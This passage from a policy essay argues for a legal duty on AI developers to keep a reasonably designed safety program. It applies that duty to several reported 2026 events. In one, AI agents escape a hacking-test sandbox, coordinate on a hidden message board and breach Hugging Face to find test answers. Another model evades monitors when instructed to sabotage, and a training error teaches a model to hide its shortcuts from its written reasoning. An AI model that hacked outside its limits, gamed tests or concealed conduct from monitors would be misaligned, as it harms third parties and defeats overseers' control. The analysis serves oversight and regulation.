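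The company has since described faster controls. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, it trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has got online. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An examiner could check this by asking the night shift to stop a harmless job and timing how long it takes. The larger uncertainty is how long people would take to decide to give the order.

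A company also has to be willing to stop. Anthropic commits to delaying a model that crosses its research threshold only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one have strong protections and its own are weaker. It reserves the right to pause at other times, and did so in November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. A discretionary pause protects the public as well as a required one while it lasts, but the company can end it whenever it chooses.

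A legal duty would require the developer to write down in advance what would make it stop and what evidence would let it resume. The duty should not include the 30-day "right to cure" in Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, at least for releases. A company can supply a missing document within 30 days, but it may be unable to undo a release.

### People and money

A developer's safety spending should keep pace with its models and the warnings they generate. The law could hardly set a percentage, because companies would relabel ordinary engineering as safety to reach it. An examiner could instead look for signs of neglect, such as a growing backlog of unread alerts or a safety team whose requests for computing power are always filled last.

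OpenAI has provided one of the few published figures for what a control costs, estimating that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A job that costs $1 million to run would therefore need roughly another $200,000 for the monitor. A cost that large is easy to cut when a deadline approaches, but the logs would show whether the company had done so. Anthropic makes one official responsible for ensuring that its policy has sufficient resources but gives no amount. If that official asked for more staff in writing and the company refused without giving a reason while alerts went unread, the breach would resemble TD Bank's.

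Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the company's safety policy and receives reports of violations. Every program should have one senior person with such duties, direct access to the board and protection against dismissal for raising concerns. Anthropic staff can also report violations to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, or to a board member if the report concerns the officer. But the officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer can propose changes to the policy as well as enforce it. Letting only the board remove the officer, as at mutual funds, would make this arrangement safer.

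OpenAI's governance framework assigns legal compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, and does not name an individual. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Google's new governance section as thin. Anthropic's proposed law and ARI's blueprint both call for a named officer, so that requirement may be among the easier elements to enact.

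### Incidents and reviews

A developer should set and meet deadlines for responding to each kind of incident, find the cause, and check whether the same fault exists elsewhere. OpenAI has a plan for classifying and investigating AI safety incidents and for reporting those that the law covers. It "may" hold a retrospective after an investigation if one is needed, but a reasonable program would require one for serious incidents. Anthropic investigates reported violations of its policy, records the findings, and updates its board every quarter. It "may" also notify the public of a serious violation, but does not commit to doing so.

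Finally, the developer should review the program at least once a year, and after every major model or serious incident. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and compares what it did with what it had promised. It also commissions an outside review about once a year. That review checks whether the company followed its policy and explicitly excludes whether the results were good, so it could not replace an assessment of adequacy. OpenAI's yearly assessment does consider whether its governance framework is adequate, but OpenAI conducts it itself.

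Regular reviews work only if the company fixes the problems they find. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a set of evaluations three days later than its three-month schedule allowed. It responded by extending the interval to six months, because it thought rushing made the tests worse. The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible, but when a company extends a deadline after missing it, an examiner should check that the later tests were better.

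### Commitments that companies have loosened

Anthropic made the most important recent change in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2024 version described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

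Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The change also weakened one of the policy's original purposes. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a writer who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains that such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because they couldn't train the next model until those safeguards were in place.

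Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI had made a similar allowance for competition in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same revision stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's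 governance framework now covers the subject again, as harmful manipulation, because the EU's Code requires developers to assess it. However, the framework sets no detailed tiers for it and describes the approach as exploratory.

Some of the smaller changes came with detailed reasons. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its main security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that criminals were more likely to trick a released model than to steal its weights, and that few employees could carry out a theft. In July 2026 it restricted the fully unredacted version of its risk reports, previously open to all staff with regular clearance, to a group of at least 200 employees.

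A duty of reasonable design would allow a company to make any of these changes, since it should be able to drop a safeguard that does not work, but would require a reason that holds regardless of the release schedule. Competitors' carelessness would be a poor reason to leave out a control that takes little effort, such as a second approval for access to weights. Their behavior is a more serious argument against a long pause, which might achieve little if other companies continued. A law that applied to every American developer would remove much of that argument, although foreign competitors would remain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports such a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as limits on the speed of development.

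### What outside reviewers have found

The most detailed review of a current program is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers one part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

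METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion about safety but doubted its judgment about the threshold. A single overall grade would have hidden that difference. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An official examiner should not need the company's permission to publish a finding.

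Reviewers who worked from the frameworks themselves shared a concern about independence. GovAI valued Anthropic's risk reports and safety roadmap but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the April revision an improvement overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Such reviews can identify missing promises but not whether a company keeps the ones it has made, so a framework that reads well is weak evidence of a good program.

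### A model clause

A legislature could state the duty briefly and list the eleven elements in a schedule. The following text is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

> 1. A frontier developer shall adopt, carry out and maintain a written safety program reasonably designed to prevent catastrophic harm from the models it develops, uses or releases.
> 2. The program shall contain every element listed in the schedule.
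> 3. Before it uses or releases a model that has crossed a threshold, the developer shall record why its tests and safeguards are adequate, counting harm to the public as well as to itself.
> 4. A developer violates this section if it omits an element, fails to carry out its program, or cannot produce reasons that a competent specialist could defend. A violation does not require harm, and harm alone does not prove a violation.
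> 5. Common practice among developers is evidence of reasonable design but does not establish it.
> 6. If the regulator finds a program inadequate, it may order specific changes and restrict the affected activity until the developer makes them.

The third paragraph corrects a fault in the accounting standard for public companies, under which prudent officials consider only their own company's losses. The fourth requires the developer to produce its reasoning, as European data protection law does. The sixth requires the regulator to specify what has to change, which addresses the Eleventh Circuit's objection in *LabMD*. A real statute would also need definitions, an appeals process and protection for trade secrets.

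### How much risk may remain

Even a perfect program of this kind would leave some risk, and the "reasonably designed" standard cannot determine how much is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, argues that unknown and pervasive misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues goals its developer did not intend, is very unlikely in the models it covers. The report also considers it "somewhat likely" that the company's controls would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. An examiner can check the evidence for both claims, but expertise in testing models does not determine whether "somewhat likely" is good enough. That depends on how much danger the public should bear in return for the technology's benefits.

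The economics of negligence also do not settle how much remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer has adopted every safeguard worth its cost. One expert puts the remaining chance of a disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 expected deaths a year. Another puts it at 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 expected deaths. If no further safeguard is worth its cost on either estimate, the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Some people would accept the remaining risk for the sake of better medicine, and others would ban the model. A legislature cannot use the Hand formula to settle this disagreement, because the formula only compares the cost of the next precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

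At present, the companies decide for themselves whether the risks are acceptable. OpenAI determines which levels of risk are acceptable under its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgment, but the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that companies may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment, and concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

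## The standard applied to events of 2026

OpenAI and Google disclosed three events in 2026 in enough detail to apply the standard to real decisions. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, OpenAI released a model that it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. In October, Google described a mistake in a training run. No American statute required either company to keep a reasonably designed safety program, but the published facts indicate roughly how a case under such a statute would go. A court may soon consider some of the same questions in the California attorney general's suit against OpenAI.

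### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would reveal the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on a research model used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from that model, which the company never planned to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

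According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had shared an improvised message board and that around 700 took part in the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the immediate consequences limited but warned that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have had much worse consequences.

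The table follows the dates in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
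| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of a shared service | It took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which had peaked between 11 and 13 July | It contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | It stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

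A regulator would probably start with monitoring. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour. The company ran it on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests, in which models with reduced safeguards were practising attacks. Knight Capital likewise had a suitable control that it had not connected to the system that needed it most. OpenAI could say that it had to remove safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but that only explains why it switched off the filters that block hacking, since a monitor that only watches does not make a model less capable. Monitoring also costs little compared with the possible damage.

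OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved that monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the version available in July might have missed the attack.

The regulator's second argument would be that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The leaders of the next response, eight days later, did not, so they repaired the service without realising that the agents were coordinating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company first understood the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem, and only later as one of models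 pursuing their tasks in ways nobody intended. A security team looking for an intruder and a research team looking for cheating could each have dismissed part of the evidence.

OpenAI's defence is strongest on containment. It had tested the isolated environment, and it could not repair a flaw that nobody had found. By its account, the incident was also the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. The regulator would answer that the test was meant to find out whether models could discover unknown flaws, so its safety should not have depended on there being none within their reach. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network isolation around such work. Whether a reasonable developer would have done so in June is a close question on which experts could disagree.

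OpenAI could cite *SolarWinds* to defend its handling of the warnings, since the judge there held that mistakes in applying a system do not prove that its design was deficient. OpenAI's staff investigated each alert and took the compromised service offline the day they discovered the problem. The company told the public within two days of the alert that led it to discover what had happened. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, although a breach of a duty of reasonable design would not require it.

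These facts suggest that OpenAI breached the standard in monitoring and response, but they do not settle whether it did in containment. The response claim would depend on the instructions the on-call staff were following on 27 June. If a written procedure required them to stop a test whose agents had left their assigned environment, and they misread the situation, the *SolarWinds* argument has some force. If no procedure covered the situation, the program lacked a necessary part. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests the old ones were unclear at best. US courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, but an examiner could ask for the procedure that applied in June.

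### Why SB 53 may not have required a report

The law firm O'Melveny summarises the four kinds of critical safety incident that California's SB 53 recognises. The theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the events of July. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that these risks include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The July events fit both descriptions. But a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and nothing on that scale occurred.

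The fourth kind, the most arguable, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The statute excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI's tests measured hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. The agents exchanged messages in a place where staff did not expect them. That is deception if the agents chose the place to avoid being seen, but probably not if it was the only place where they could leave a note. The agents' recorded reasoning might settle the question, but only OpenAI and the investigators it admitted have seen most of it.

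A report about Hugging Face would have added little to what OpenAI announced on 21 July. An earlier report about OpenAI's own systems could have been far more useful. If the law had covered the compromise that staff discovered on 5 July, SB 53's 15-day limit would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July, a week after the worst of the attack. AB 1, which the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced in December, has a 24-hour limit. Under that limit, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 6 July, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The state might not have understood the danger any better than OpenAI did, but it could have asked why testing was about to resume.

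SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the text quoted by Sidley. The state could learn from those summaries whether OpenAI had considered that a hacking test might escape, though they would not report that one had. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

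### The "Critical" rating of Astra

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. According to the passage that Platformer quotes, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

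On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for Astra and was pausing internal work on the model unless that work met stricter security requirements. It then encrypted copies of the model, monitored all work in which Astra used tools, and required new versions to pass an alignment test before staff could use them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released GPT-6 Astra two days later. At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced hacking work.

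OpenAI promised to halt until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August. It kept its promise if it had already specified those safeguards when it continued the smaller work, which a dated document would show. If it wrote them afterwards, it broke its own framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53.

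Platformer also asked whether the research model behind the July attack qualified as Critical, and OpenAI did not answer. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model to receive that rating. The July model had found and exploited unknown flaws at two companies without human direction. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that the model fell short, though an examiner would want to see that argument in writing.

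It is harder to tell whether Astra's safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting past the model's own refusals. This estimate leaves out the separate classifiers that screen requests and the team that investigates suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower, but nobody outside the company can tell from the refusal rate how much lower.

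OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding infrastructure when given a very hard task, as the agents had in July. Sol tried to in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that models can sometimes recognise a test.

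The regulator's best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second layer of protection while finding that it had become less effective. The company would reply that it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol when nobody tells it to, and that a company with a cosmetic safety program would not have looked for the problem.

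*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, bears on the rating. It reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. The network had no planted way in, but nobody was actively defending it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

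These results support OpenAI's decision to rate the models Critical, and they weaken any claim that the company was exaggerating. An earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less conclusive. It found that the model solved 39 percent of Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for Sol, but none in the top category. AISI's results don't show whether the safeguards work, because the institute tested the models with them switched off.

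The standard favours OpenAI on process, because the company acted before it was certain, delayed parts of the work, restricted the most dangerous uses and published unflattering results. Neither side could prove its case about the strength of the safeguards from the published evidence, so the burden of proof would decide the outcome. The most useful missing evidence is how the complete system, with every safeguard running, performed against skilled attackers before release, and what result OpenAI had decided in advance would be good enough. An examiner should ask for a separate answer for GPT-6.2 Astra, since results from testing the earlier model's safeguards might not hold for a more capable successor.

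### Google's accidental training penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read that text for signs of cheating or sabotage. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to omit the evidence and continue the behaviour. For this reason, Google does not penalise written reasoning, but it did so by accident in one training run. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) explains that the company meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts in its tasks, but the penalty was also applied to its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

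A regulator could argue that Google damaged one of its own safety controls. Settings that determine what a model learns should get at least the second check that Knight Capital's router code did not. If one engineer could change the penalty without review, Google's program would have had a gap before anything went wrong.

Google could answer that a reasonably designed system should catch errors as well as prevent them. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and might have concluded that training was going well. Google found the opposite because it could detect shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention. This is good evidence that the test worked, and publishing the figures warned other developers about a mistake they could easily make.

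Google has the stronger argument. Neither the SEC's compliance rule nor the GDPR treats a failure by itself as proof of a breach. Penalising the disclosure would also encourage developers to look less carefully for faults. But publication should not excuse everything, because a company could announce a fault without fixing it, or publish one error to distract from others.

The verdict could change if Google had used a model from the affected run for important work before it discovered the error, or had trained later models on that model's output. It would also matter whether Google checked its other runs for the same mistake, a step that Knight Capital skipped after its 2011 loss. A regulator could ask for the results of such a check, or order one if Google had not done it, without seeking a penalty.

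### The outcome under three duties

The table compares the events under a developer's duty to follow its own framework, a duty to keep a reasonably designed program, and a fixed technical limit. The technical limits are invented for the comparison.

| Event | Follow your own framework | Keep a reasonably designed program | Obey a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Breach only if OpenAI had promised these controls for internal tests | Probable breach in monitoring and response; containment uncertain | "No unauthorised internet access by agents": broken by 26 May |
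| Astra's release | Compliance, if OpenAI specified its safeguards before continuing development | Sound process; strength of safeguards unproven | "No release of a model that can break into a hardened network": broken, whatever the safeguards |
| Google's training error | Breach if Google's framework promised not to penalise reasoning | Probably no breach, if Google fixed the cause and checked other runs | "No penalty on written reasoning": broken by accident |

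The duty to follow a framework produces the oddest results. The most serious of the three events might not violate OpenAI's governance framework, because that framework covers internal use only in some cases. Google's harmless-looking accident could violate a framework that contained a clear promise about written reasoning. SB 53's good-faith exemption would not help Google, because it covers false statements, not broken promises.

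A fixed limit works best on the Hugging Face incident. Agents first gained unauthorised internet access in May. If a rule had required OpenAI to stop and report when that happened, the on-call staff would have had nothing to decide on 27 June. Staff would still have had to notice the access and recognise it as a violation, but at least one team did so in late May. The rule would be easy to write because it depends on what a system does, which logs can show, and not on how dangerous a model is.

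The limit on Astra would be much harder to write well. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had completed the institute's hardest simulation. If a legislature had used the April test as its limit, it would have banned models that later became fairly ordinary. If it had waited for a better test, it would have had no limit when Astra arrived. A limit based on either test would also have kept Astra from defenders who could use it to find and repair flaws, however good its safeguards were.

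A reasonable-design duty separates the cases more sensibly than either alternative, but it requires more from the regulator. An official needs a log entry to enforce the limit on internet access, but proving that OpenAI's response in June was badly designed requires the procedure, the messages between teams and someone who can explain what a competent developer would have done. METR and Redwood Research obtained some of that evidence with OpenAI's cooperation, and Jackson and Ford found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident. A regulator could not rely on cooperation from a company it might penalise, so the duty would need to come with a legal right to the records.
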